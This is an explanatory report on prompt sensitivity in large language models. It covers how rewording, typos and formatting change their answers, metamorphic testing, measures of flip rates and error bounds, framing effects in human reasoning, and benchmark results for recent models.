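# Should AI systems be more robust than people to how a task is presented?

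## What counts as an incidental change in how a task is presented?

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of an AI system to answer the same task differently when only its presentation differs. It matters to people who put questions to chatbots, to companies that build products on them and to researchers who rank AI systems by test scores, because two people rarely phrase a request in the same way. Some differences in phrasing are trivial and others change what the person is asking for. Take the request "What is 15% of the total of these three invoices: 240, 310 and 450?" It might also arrive in any of these forms:

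- retyped in capitals: "WHAT IS 15% OF THE TOTAL OF THESE THREE INVOICES: 240, 310 AND 450?"
- misspelt: "What is 15% of the totl of these three invocies: 240, 310 and 450?"
- reformatted, with each amount on its own line under the heading "Invoices"
- paraphrased: "Add up my invoices for 240, 310 and 450. How much is fifteen per cent of that?"
- politely padded: "Good morning! I'm finally doing my accounts. Would you mind telling me what 15% of the total of these three invoices is: 240, 310 and 450? Thank you so much."

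The invoices come to 1,000, so the right reply to all five messages is 150. This holds only because the task is a sum. If the sender wanted the sentence proofread, the reply should point out "totl", and if the sender wanted a word count, the greeting would change the answer.

### Models, prompts and equivalent answers

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, is a program that continues text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as a machine that predicts the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". The program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats.

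A prompt is the full text or image that someone gives the system, including the task, any instructions and any worked examples. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs. Each call draws one output from that distribution, so two calls with the same prompt can return different answers. Operators can set the sampling "temperature" to zero, so that the system always picks the most probable token. Even then, the online services through which most people use these models do not reliably give the same answer to the same prompt, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines.

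A system f is invariant under T, a change that affects only the presentation of a prompt x, if f(T(x)) is equivalent to f(x). Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the stricter classical form, f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is the change and the two outputs must be identical. Few users need identical outputs from a language model, since "150" and "The answer is 150" are different strings but give the same answer. When Pres and colleagues apply the definition to sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe, they require only that the two replies mean the same thing.

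How much two replies may differ depends on what the reply is for. An accountant will accept "150" or "one hundred and fifty", but a spreadsheet that needs digits will fail on the second. If an examiner moves the right option in a multiple-choice question from A to C, the reply should change from "A" to "C". Mathematicians call this equivariance, which means that a change in the input calls for a matching change in the output. If the examiner marks the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, the correct answer stays the same, and the case can be treated as invariance.

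Which changes are incidental depends on the task, so no single list of them holds for every task. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the notion of an oracle, meaning whatever fixes the right answer, such as a human judge. A change to the input is a "nuisance" if the oracle's answer stays the same and "semantic" if it does not. An incidental change is a nuisance change in how a task is presented, one that leaves the right answers or actions the same. Misspelling "total" as "totl", for example, is incidental when the task is to add up a column of numbers but not when the task is to proofread it.

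### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A tester ordinarily needs to know the right output to recognise a wrong one, but for many programs nobody knows the right output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test such programs in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network no one can easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester does not know the true distance.

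Chen and colleagues qualified the test in two ways, both of which also apply to language. The two runs may return different routes of the same length, so the tester compares only the distances. The test also does not apply to a network with one-way links, because swapping the ends there creates a different problem.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into language processing, naming metamorphic tests as their inspiration. In their invariance tests, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and checks that it does not. For example, changing "thanks" to "thakns" in a message to an airline should not change whether a program classifies the customer as happy. In their directional expectation tests, the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. Adding "You are lame." to the message, for instance,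 must not make the program rate it as more positive.

The number of such tests has since grown. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gathers 191 relations between inputs and outputs from 44 papers. Many require the outputs to be equivalent, but a good number require them to differ. For example, in sentiment analysis, where a program judges the feeling in a text, changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should make the result stronger.

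This kind of testing works without an answer key, but only if the change is guaranteed to be harmless, which is hard to guarantee for ordinary language. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 apparent violations by hand and found that a large share were false alarms.

### Kinds of change

The changes researchers try fall roughly into five kinds. Each kind includes some changes that are harmless and some that alter the task, as the table below shows. The pairs of questions about named people come from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used them to test whether programs could recognise duplicate questions.

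| Kind of change | Incidental | Changes the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typography and format | Setting out the invoices as a list | Replacing "." with "!" when the task is to judge strength of feeling |
| Spelling | "totl" in a sum | "totl" in a text to proofread |
| Wording | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" |
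| Order of material | "Is Nicole related to Heather?" / "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" |
| Added irrelevant matter | A greeting before a sum | A greeting, when the task is to reply in the same tone |

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes by the part of the prompt they affect. Its four groups are word manipulation (such as typos and stray spaces), padding (quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt), augmentation (personas or emotional phrases) and paraphrase. The paper counts a change as "semantics-preserving" if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing a reader needs to find that answer. This rule is sensible for exam questions with an answer key, but it would be too permissive for requests for advice, where a line such as "I am a nurse" may properly change what a good reply contains.

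Paraphrases need the most checking because they are meant to ask for exactly the same thing, but new wording can add a new fact. For example, *AlienBench* (2026) tests originality by asking models to describe a creature living on an alien planet, and one of its rewordings stated that the creature had "evolved" there.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, show how much filtering a careful study needs. They had one language model write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second program checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. Human annotators read about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.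 So a few per cent of the pairs arguably asked different questions. That share is small, but it matters when a study reports that a few per cent of answers changed. A stricter check with several judges raised the agreement, and the study's conclusions held.

### Attacks, reruns and new subject matter

Three other things can change an answer, and studies of rewording sometimes let them in by accident.

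Some changes in presentation are deliberate attacks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes adversarial examples as malicious inputs crafted to make a model err. An attack can look just like an innocent rewording, but the wording is chosen differently. An attacker may try thousands of harmless-looking variants and keep the one that makes the model fail, whereas an ordinary user sends whichever comes to mind. The attacker's success rate therefore describes the worst case and is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter a failure.

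An answer may also change by chance between two runs of an identical prompt, because of sampling. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this variation by holding the prompt, the documents and the system's settings fixed. A model can be stable across reruns but not across wordings. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same gene data with two similar instructions, and the genes they selected depended on the instruction, even when repeating each instruction produced nearly the same list every time. The two instructions differed slightly in emphasis, however, so part of the gap may have been a fair response to a different request.

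Changing the subject matter changes the task, not just its presentation. If someone replaces the invoice for 240 with one for 260, the sum is different, and a system that gets the second wrong has failed at a new problem. Some invariance tests change the subject matter on purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped "Cuba" for "Canada" in a customer's message, on the ground that the customer's mood stays the same. Such a test is useful, especially for detecting bias towards places or people, but it changes what the message is about, so failing it is not evidence that the system is sensitive to presentation.

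### Excessive invariance

A program that replied "150" to every prompt would pass any invariance test on the invoice question but would be useless. Excessive invariance means failing to change the output when a change in the input alters the right answer. The term comes from work on image recognition by Jacobsen and colleagues, who could replace the visible content of almost any picture without changing a network's probabilities for any of the 1,000 categories.

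In text, changing one word can reverse a task. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) replaced pivotal words in 50 programming exercises, such as changing "max" to "min". They then ran the models' programs against the tests for the original exercises, which a program should fail if the model followed the edited wording. Only 54% of the programs stopped passing.

The figure is rough. It comes from models of mid-2025, and a program that fails the old tests may simply be broken rather than a solution to the new task. The function also kept its original name in these runs. A descriptive name could still point to the old task, so a human programmer might reasonably have taken the edited word for the mistake. When Ismailov and Asanova used a neutral name instead, the median share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%, so about a third still solved the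 old task rather than the one in the prompt.

Reducing one of these faults can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, reports that pushing a classifier too hard to ignore small changes makes it ignore meaningful ones as well. A robustness test that contains only harmless edits cannot detect that second problem.

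### Measuring the effect

Suppose a researcher puts ten questions to a model, each in wording A and in wording B, and marks the answers.

| Questions | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | right | right |
| 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

Accuracy is 80% under either wording, but questions 8 and 9, 20% of the total, flip: the model's answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when only the presentation changes. A researcher who compared only the two scores would miss these flips and conclude that wording makes no difference. The model answers 70% of the questions correctly under every wording tested (all-wordings accuracy) and 90% correctly under at least one (any-wording accuracy).

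Published studies use "flip" and related terms for different quantities. Faghih and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of questions a model gets right in the original wording for which the most common answer across all wordings is wrong. If A is the original wording and B's answers stand in for the most common ones, that is one question in eight, or 12.5%. Romanou and colleagues compute a "brittleness" score, which is the share of the total variance in right and wrong marks that occurs within questions rather than between easy and hard ones. For the ten questions, the total variance is 0.16, of which 0.05 lies within questions, so brittleness is about 31%. The same twenty marks yield 20%, 12.5% or 31% depending on the definition, so it is a mistake to compare headline figures across studies without checking how each was defined.

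The number of wordings also matters, because adding more can lower all-wordings accuracy but never raise it, and can raise any-wording accuracy but never lower it. Faghih and colleagues read any-wording accuracy as an approximate ceiling on what a model knows. That is plausible for the open-ended answers they mostly collected, but on a four-option test, a model that guessed at random on each wording would choose the right option at least once in ten wordings for about 94% of the questions.

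Random variation alone can look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, regardless of phrasing. Over two wordings, its expected all-wordings accuracy is 64% and its any-wording accuracy is 96%. On average, 32% of its answers flip, which is more than in the example above. Before attributing any flip to wording, a researcher needs a rerun baseline, a measure of how much outputs differ when the identical prompt runs again. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) obtained one by running 50 unchanged prompts 30 times each on four model configurations. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers who edit a prompt to see what happens should likewise compare the effect with that of a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text.

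Many studies lack such a comparison. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding (temperature zero) to remove chance, but this does not remove it completely on online services. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once. They acknowledge that they cannot separate chance from wording, so they treat the share of variation they attribute to presentation as an upper bound.

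## Why should a reasoner's answer not depend on how a formula is written?

Counting changed answers does not settle whether a change is a fault. For formulas, a short argument concludes that it is:

1. A formula is a pattern of symbols, and every handwritten or printed copy with that pattern is a copy of the same formula.
2. Its truth or value belongs to the formula, so all the copies share it. "7 − 5" equals 2 in pencil and in print.
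3. Someone who asks about the formula wants to know that truth or value.
4. The question has exactly one right answer.
5. Therefore, if a reasoner gives different answers to two copies of one formula, at least one of those answers is wrong.

The conclusion does not show which answer is wrong or how the mistake arose. It also applies only to answers, so a reasoner may take longer over an untidy version of the formula, or explain its working differently, without breaking any rule.

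### A minimum error rate

The share of questions on which a system's answer changes with the form sets a minimum for its error rate. Suppose a researcher asks a system n questions, each in equivalent forms A and B, and the two answers differ on a share d of the questions. At most one answer to each of those questions is right, so at least dn of the 2n answers are wrong, and the average error rate over the two forms is at least d/2. If the answers differ on 10% of the questions, at least 5% of all the answers are wrong.

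The true error rate is often higher. Let w be the share of questions on which the answers differ and both are wrong, and s the share on which the system gives the same wrong answer twice. The average error rate is exactly d/2 + w/2 + s. In the earlier example of ten questions, two flipped and one was wrong in both wordings. If that last question got the same wrong answer twice, d is 20% and s is 10%, which gives the 20% error rate in the table. Disagreement alone would show only that the error rate is at least 10%.

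When a question is written in more than two equivalent forms, a reasoner's share of right answers cannot exceed the share of its most common answer. If it answers "2" to seven forms and something else to the other three, at least three of its ten answers are wrong.

A researcher can calculate this minimum without an answer key, as in metamorphic testing. The minimum holds whatever caused the disagreement, including chance, so the researcher needs the rerun baseline only to tell how much of d comes from the notation.

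Although disagreement proves error, answers can agree and still be wrong. A system that answers "7" to every question has a d of zero but is as useless as the program that always replied "150". More realistically, a pupil who believes that a negative number times a negative number is negative will make the same mistake whatever handwriting the problem is in.

### Types, tokens and notation

The argument relies on two marks on paper being copies of one formula. Philosophers, following the American logician C. S. Peirce, call the shared pattern a type and each copy a token (Dilworth 2003, *A Refutation of Goodman's Type-Token Theory of Notation*). The letter "a" is a type, and each printed "a" is a token of it.

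Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), asked what a set of marks must be like for this to work. Dilworth discusses two of his conditions. Disjointness means that no mark belongs to more than one character. Finite differentiation means, roughly, that a reader can tell the tokens of one character from the tokens of another. Goodman held that alphabets, numerals and basic musical notation meet both conditions. A thick 7 and a thin 7 are both 7, so a reader may ignore the thickness. A drawing does not meet the conditions, because any slight thickening of a line may matter.

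Alan Turing had a practical reason for a similar restriction. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), the paper that introduced his model of a computing machine, he imagined a person calculating on squared paper with only a finite number of different symbols. He argued that if there were infinitely many, some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In a footnote he treated a symbol as the inked part of a square and defined the distance between two symbols by how much ink must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Under that definition, only finitely many symbols can all be at least a given distance apart, so a reader with limited eyesight can distinguish only finitely many.

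In 1936, working independently of Turing, Emil Post described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and only has to read whether a box is marked or empty (reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli, 1989, *Turing and Post on Computability*). The philosopher John Haugeland used chess to make a related point about formal systems in general. A wooden knight and an ivory knight are the same piece, provided the players can tell a knight from a bishop.

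Recognising a formula can take work even with a finite stock of symbols. Turing remarked that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same. A reader looking up Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper would have to compare the numbers digit by digit, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. A reasoner whose logic is sound can therefore still give a wrong answer by misreading a formula, and the remedy is better reading.

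Dilworth objects to the whole scheme with an invented example. A night-club owner who also sells stationery paints "din" on clear plastic to warn customers about the noise. Seen from the other side, the paint reads "nib", which advertises the pens. One token then belongs to two words, which violates disjointness. Dilworth concludes that marks stand for letters only under the conventions of some community. In a suitable cipher, "xyz" stands for "nib", and *Macbeth* is still the same text when a computer stores each letter as a number.

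The formula argument still holds if we count two marks as copies of one formula when they stand for the same formula under the convention that writer and reader share. This condition matters in practice because "1.000" means one in London and one thousand in Berlin, and "10" means ten in decimal notation and two in binary. A reasoner can therefore give different answers to "1.000" in an English letter and in a German one without making a mistake.

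### Unreadable and ambiguous formulas

Sometimes a reader cannot tell which formula is on the page. Suppose a handwritten sum could be 3 + 1 or 3 + 7, and a careful reader thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 3 + 1. The reader should answer "4" to a printed "3 + 1", but should answer the handwritten sum with "4, if that is a 1", or ask which digit it is. The replies differ, but neither is an error. Answering "4" both times would be more consistent, but it would be wrong for 40% of such handwritten sums, and the person who asked would not know that the digit was unclear.

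Researchers calculating d should therefore count only the pairs in which the system answers both times, and report requests for clarification separately. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by always asking for clarification.

Some legible strings are ambiguous too. The expression 6/2(1+2) equals 9 if the reader works from left to right and 1 if they treat 2(1+2) as a single unit. People use both conventions, so the question has no single right answer until someone picks a convention. The best reply names the convention it follows or gives both values. A system that answers "9" to one copy and "1" to another may be able to defend each answer, but it still misleads a user who reads only one of them.

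### How much sameness to demand

The argument began with copies of a single string, but people often stretch it to cover anything that means the same, or even anything that follows logically. Each of these demands is stronger than the one before.

| What should leave the answer unchanged | Example | What the reasoner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same string in another hand | "7 − 5" in pencil and in print | To recognise the symbols |
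| The same statement in other words | "7 − 5" and "What is 5 less than 7?" | To understand the language |
| Any logically equivalent statement | "If it rains, the match is off" and "If the match is on, it is not raining" | To see every logical consequence |

A reader who can make out the symbols can always meet the demand about handwriting.

Rewording is harder to define, because sameness of meaning has no agreed definition. Goodman's test for synonymy requires that two words apply to the same things and that compounds built from them do too. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, but a picture of a unicorn is not a picture of a centaur. According to *Nelson Goodman's 'Theory of Symbols'*, no two words pass this test. In practice, a rewording has to be the same only for the purpose at hand, as "7 − 5" and "5 less than 7" are for anyone who wants the number. Even by that standard,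 it can be unclear what counts as a rewording. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) lists "5 + x = 7" and "7 − 5 = x" among several ways of presenting one computation, but getting from one to the other takes a step of algebra.

No reasoner can give the same answer to all logically equivalent formulas and also always answer correctly. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure decides whether a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is provable. For each computing machine, he constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine at some point prints a 0. A procedure for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which he had already shown no procedure can do.

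Turing had shown that nobody can decide for every formula whether it is provable. It follows that nobody can always tell whether two formulas are logically equivalent. A formula is provable exactly when it is equivalent to "P or not P", so anyone who could always recognise equivalent formulas could decide whether a given formula is provable by comparing it with that one. A machine that lists all the provable formulas will eventually confirm any equivalence that holds, but when an equivalence fails, the search may run for ever.

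Equivalence is easier to test in some parts of mathematics. A program that exactly adds and multiplies whole numbers gives the same result for every expression with the same value. In propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if", anyone can test whether two formulas are equivalent by checking every combination of true and false. But 50 basic statements have more than a quadrillion combinations, so this method can be useless in practice.

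Philosophers call the same difficulty logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. One common theory treats a person's information as the set of possible worlds it leaves open. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, objects that on this theory people could never learn anything from the consequences of what they know, though they clearly often do. Classical information theory for sentences has a similar flaw. Sequoiah-Grayson (2006) points out in *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* that it assigns the same information to all logically equivalent sentences and none to logical truths, so a reader who fit this theory would also learn nothing from a proof.

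None of this removes the minimum error rate. If a system calls one of two equivalent statements true and the other false, one answer is wrong, however hard the equivalence is to see. Such an error may reflect limits that every reasoner has, whereas a different answer to the same sum in clearer handwriting suggests a fault in how the system reads. A reasoner that answers "true" to one statement and "I don't know" to its obscure equivalent has not contradicted itself. A fair standard is that a reasoner should not contradict itself over equivalences it could find with the time and effort available.

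### Mathematics as communication

Boguraev and colleagues raise the most serious objection to ignoring form. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, so the arrangement of a formula carries information. Someone who writes 3(x + 3) instead of 3x + 9 may be pointing out the common factor. They cite earlier research in which even expert mathematicians treated the right-hand side of an equation as an explanation of the left. On this view, some of what researchers call brittleness is a sensible response to how people communicate.

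Their evidence comes from two experiments. In one, they generated five sets of 200 pairs of equations, where each pair was one equation written in both directions. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o turned each equation into a school word problem. Then, in a separate prompt, it received only the word problem and had to recover the equation. It returned the equation in its original direction 52% of the time and reversed it 0.2% of the time. In the remaining cases it recovered neither version.

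In an example from Boguraev and colleagues, a model turned 4 + 3x = 9x − 2 into a story about Sally, who has 4 candies plus 3 for every sticker, and Jimmy, who has 9 for every sticker but loses 2. It turned the reversed equation into a story about Alex, who has nine packs of trading cards and gives two cards away. The equation's direction therefore affected the story. But a random generator produced the equations, so their direction had no intended meaning, and the model may have just told each story from left to right and read it back the same way. Both stories also have the solution x = 1, so a system could detect the direction every time and still give the same, correct answer.

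The other experiment concerned the order of steps in rules and proofs. The researchers took ten examples from a study in which mathematicians had reacted to formulas in unnatural orders, and rearranged the expressions in every possible way. They then measured the surprisal of each version in four small open models. Surprisal is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. The models favoured the natural order in nine of the ten examples. The exception was the product rule from calculus, written with f and g, a notation the mathematicians had also found odd. When the researchers used f(x) and g(x) instead, the models favoured the natural order.

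The preference largely remained when the researchers reworded the examples and replaced the variables with emojis, so the models had not merely memorised familiar lines. Extra training in mathematics made no significant difference in the two models that had it. However, surprisal only measures how likely a model is to produce a text, so a model can assign a low probability to a proof in reverse order and still judge it correct.

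Boguraev and colleagues say that future systems should keep the correctness and robustness of symbolic solvers, programs that work only with the formal content, and add sensitivity to what the writer is trying to get across. Their view fits the formula argument if the way an equation is written affects the explanation but not the answer. A pupil who writes 3(x + 3) = 12 might get the hint "divide both sides by 3", and one who writes 3x + 9 = 12 might get "subtract 9 from both sides", but both should learn that x is 1.

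The objection is stronger when the question is about the form itself. The answer to "Is this fraction in lowest terms?" is "yes" for 1/2 and "no" for 2/4, although the two fractions are equal. Someone who asks this is asking about how the fraction is written, not its value, so the argument does not apply.

### From formulas to instructions

The argument is weaker still for instructions and requests for advice, because the right response depends on what the sender wants and knows, and the wording is evidence of both. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie developed this point for decisions that change with how the options are described. Many researchers had assumed that a rational patient must respond the same way whether a treatment is described as having a 20% death rate or an 80% survival rate.

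One justification for the assumption is that if statements A and B are logically equivalent, anything that follows from A also follows from B. Sher and McKenzie accept this but point out that a listener also learns that the speaker chose to say A, and "the speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B". If speakers are more likely to say A when a background condition C holds than when it doesn't, then hearing A makes C more probable than hearing B does.

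Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information-equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They had participants roll a die with black and white sides six times and describe the result. When each color came up three times, 83% of participants described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they expected, so their choice of description could tell a listener something about the die.

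A listener can use those figures to infer whether the die is mostly white or mostly black. Suppose the listener has not seen the die and thinks the two equally likely. On hearing "black three times out of six", the listener should put the chance of a mostly white die at 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. On hearing "white three times out of six", the listener should put it at 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports describe the same rolls, but a listener who treated them alike would ignore evidence about the die.

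Listeners do pick up such cues. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one. When the experimenter then asked for "a half-empty cup", they handed over the glass that had started full more often than when asked for "a half-full cup". Similarly, a doctor who speaks of a 20% death rate may be hinting that this is high for such a treatment. In an example from Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), describing ground beef as "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than that.

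The evidence is more limited for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a preliminary experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants chose between two programmes against a disease, one that would save 200 of 600 people for certain and one that was a gamble, and then described the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording hinted at the speaker's preference, but Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether such hints explain why people's choices shift in such problems.

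The philosopher Paul Grice used the word implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating it. "Some of the tests failed" is true even if all of them failed, but a listener will usually infer that some passed, because a speaker who knew otherwise would have said "all". Instructions have implicatures too. "Keep it under 100 words" and "Use at most 99 words" set the same limit, but the second suggests that a person or a web form will count the words. A writer might sensibly aim for 80 words after the first instruction and check the total twice after the second.

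### Where the argument still applies

Wording can justify a different answer only if it is evidence of something relevant to the answer. A long, polite greeting may show that the sender is new to bookkeeping, which could justify a fuller explanation, but it isn't evidence about the total of three invoices.

The change should also be proportional to the evidence. The listener in the dice example should move to about 70%, not to certainty. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leaked information justifies the direction of the shifts in typical experiments, so a very large shift may still be a mistake. Sometimes the wording deserves no weight. Leong (2018) reports that when speakers and listeners had competing interests, speakers stopped choosing their descriptions in the usual way, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different descriptions. A customer has similar reason to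 ignore whether an advertisement says "75% lean" or "25% fat".

When a researcher testing an AI system rewords a request at random, the choice of wording carries no information. The system usually cannot know that, just as Sher and McKenzie's listeners could not have known whether a speaker had tossed a coin. So when the request is for advice, a changed reply may be a reasonable response to what the wording would normally imply.

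The minimum error rate can allow for rewordings that change the right answer. Let d be the share of questions on which the two answers differ, and j the share whose right answer differs between the two wordings. Differing answers don't prove an error on the questions counted in j. Wherever else the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the average error rate is at least (d − j)/2. Suppose answers differ on 10% of the questions and, as in the study by Faghih and colleagues, 2% to 8% of the paraphrases do not match. If every mismatched pair has different right answers, the minimum error rate drops from 5% to between 1% and 4%. For requests for advice, j could be as large as d, and then disagreement alone would not prove any error.

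## How much does rewording or reformatting change what current AI systems answer?

In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing or separators, could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, by up to 76 percentage points. Later studies tested stronger models and more kinds of change, and most of the effects they reported were far smaller. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller versions of GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in the second half of 2025. None of these three groups tested a commercial model released in 2026, so their figures may not describe the newest systems.

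### Steady scores, changing answers

Faghih and colleagues drew questions from four benchmarks, which are fixed question sets used to compare models: short factual questions from SimpleQA, questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, school word problems from GSM8K, and harder mathematics from MATH-500. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Each GSM8K question had about eight paraphrases.

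Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points between the original wording and the paraphrases. The largest fall was 7.3 points, for a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 on MATH-500. Individual answers were less steady. For some models, the mark for the original wording differed from the most common mark across all wordings on 23% of the questions. The small Qwen model's marks differed on 23% of TruthfulQA questions, but it scored 16.9% either way because its gains and losses cancelled out.

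Larger models changed less often. These are the figures for GPT-4.1, all in per cent:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions whose mark changed | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 84.6 |

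The last two columns can differ widely because one failure among nine or so wordings is enough to lower all-wordings accuracy, while it takes failures in about half of them to change the most common mark. On GSM8K, only 3% of the marks changed, but GPT-4.1 solved only 70% of the problems in every wording. Most of its failures must fall on a minority of the problems. If every wording of every problem had the same independent 10% chance of failing, GPT-4.1 would have solved fewer than 40% of the problems in all nine wordings instead of 70%.

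Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's marks differed across wordings. In their main table, this share is as high as 47%, again for small models, and is 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. The 15% does not fit the table above, because a model that is right on 94% of the problems in their original wording, but right in every wording for only 70%, must have conflicting marks on at least 24%. The rates in the paper's appendix imply about 26% for GPT-4.1 and about 65% for the smallest Qwen model. The tables must rest on different counts, so the exact share is uncertain, and the true maximum may be higher than 47%.

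Responses to the factual questions were marked as right, wrong or declined, and many of the changes in marks were between answering and declining. A user who gets a date for one wording and "I don't know" for another has reason to be puzzled, but the two responses don't contradict each other. GPT-4o declined 56% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 64% of the paraphrases. Its share of right answers fell by 2.4 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 5.3.

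A model can also look steady because it declines to answer. Qwen 2.5 7B's marks changed on fewer than 2% of the SimpleQA questions because it declined 97% of them.

On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 gave different numbers for two randomly chosen wordings of the same problem about 10% of the time. At least one of two different answers must be wrong, so the error rate had to be at least about 5%. The actual error rate was 10%, which is consistent with that minimum.

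### Typos, padding and paraphrase

Romanou and colleagues applied each of 15 changes, sorted into four groups, to every question in six multiple-choice tests and measured how far accuracy fell. The table shows the largest drop in each group, in percentage points averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Padding | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
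| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a loss of about 21% by the smallest Llama model in the table when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. The same quotation marks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than two points, and extra spaces or blank lines in the same places raised it by a point or more.

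Every model did worse when words were damaged, but the tests damaged the text heavily. At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo. The change that lowered Claude's score most inserted up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Few people send messages like that. When the researchers varied the number of typos for two of the larger open models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as typos increased, so one or two typos in a message should lower accuracy much less than the table suggests. Putting spaces around punctuation marks lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points.

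Paraphrasing barely affected most of these models. Claude lost less than half a point under each of three kinds of paraphrase, and both Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and that a language model may turn an awkward question into more standard prose. Questions reworded by people might be harder.

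GPT-5 is the exception, losing between 4.6 and 5.7 points under each kind of paraphrase. Changes in the questions' meaning cannot easily explain this, since Claude answered paraphrases from the same source about as well as the originals. But GPT-5 also lost about four points when a persona was added to the prompt, and almost as much when spaces were added to the punctuation. Because such different changes led to similar losses, the cause may be something the altered runs had in common, although the padding runs showed no such loss. The result also depends heavily on which tests are included, and the 95% interval for the worst paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and treat its scores as a lower bound on what it can do.

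Changes can compound. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by up to 45 points. The order in which the researchers applied the two changes also affected the score.

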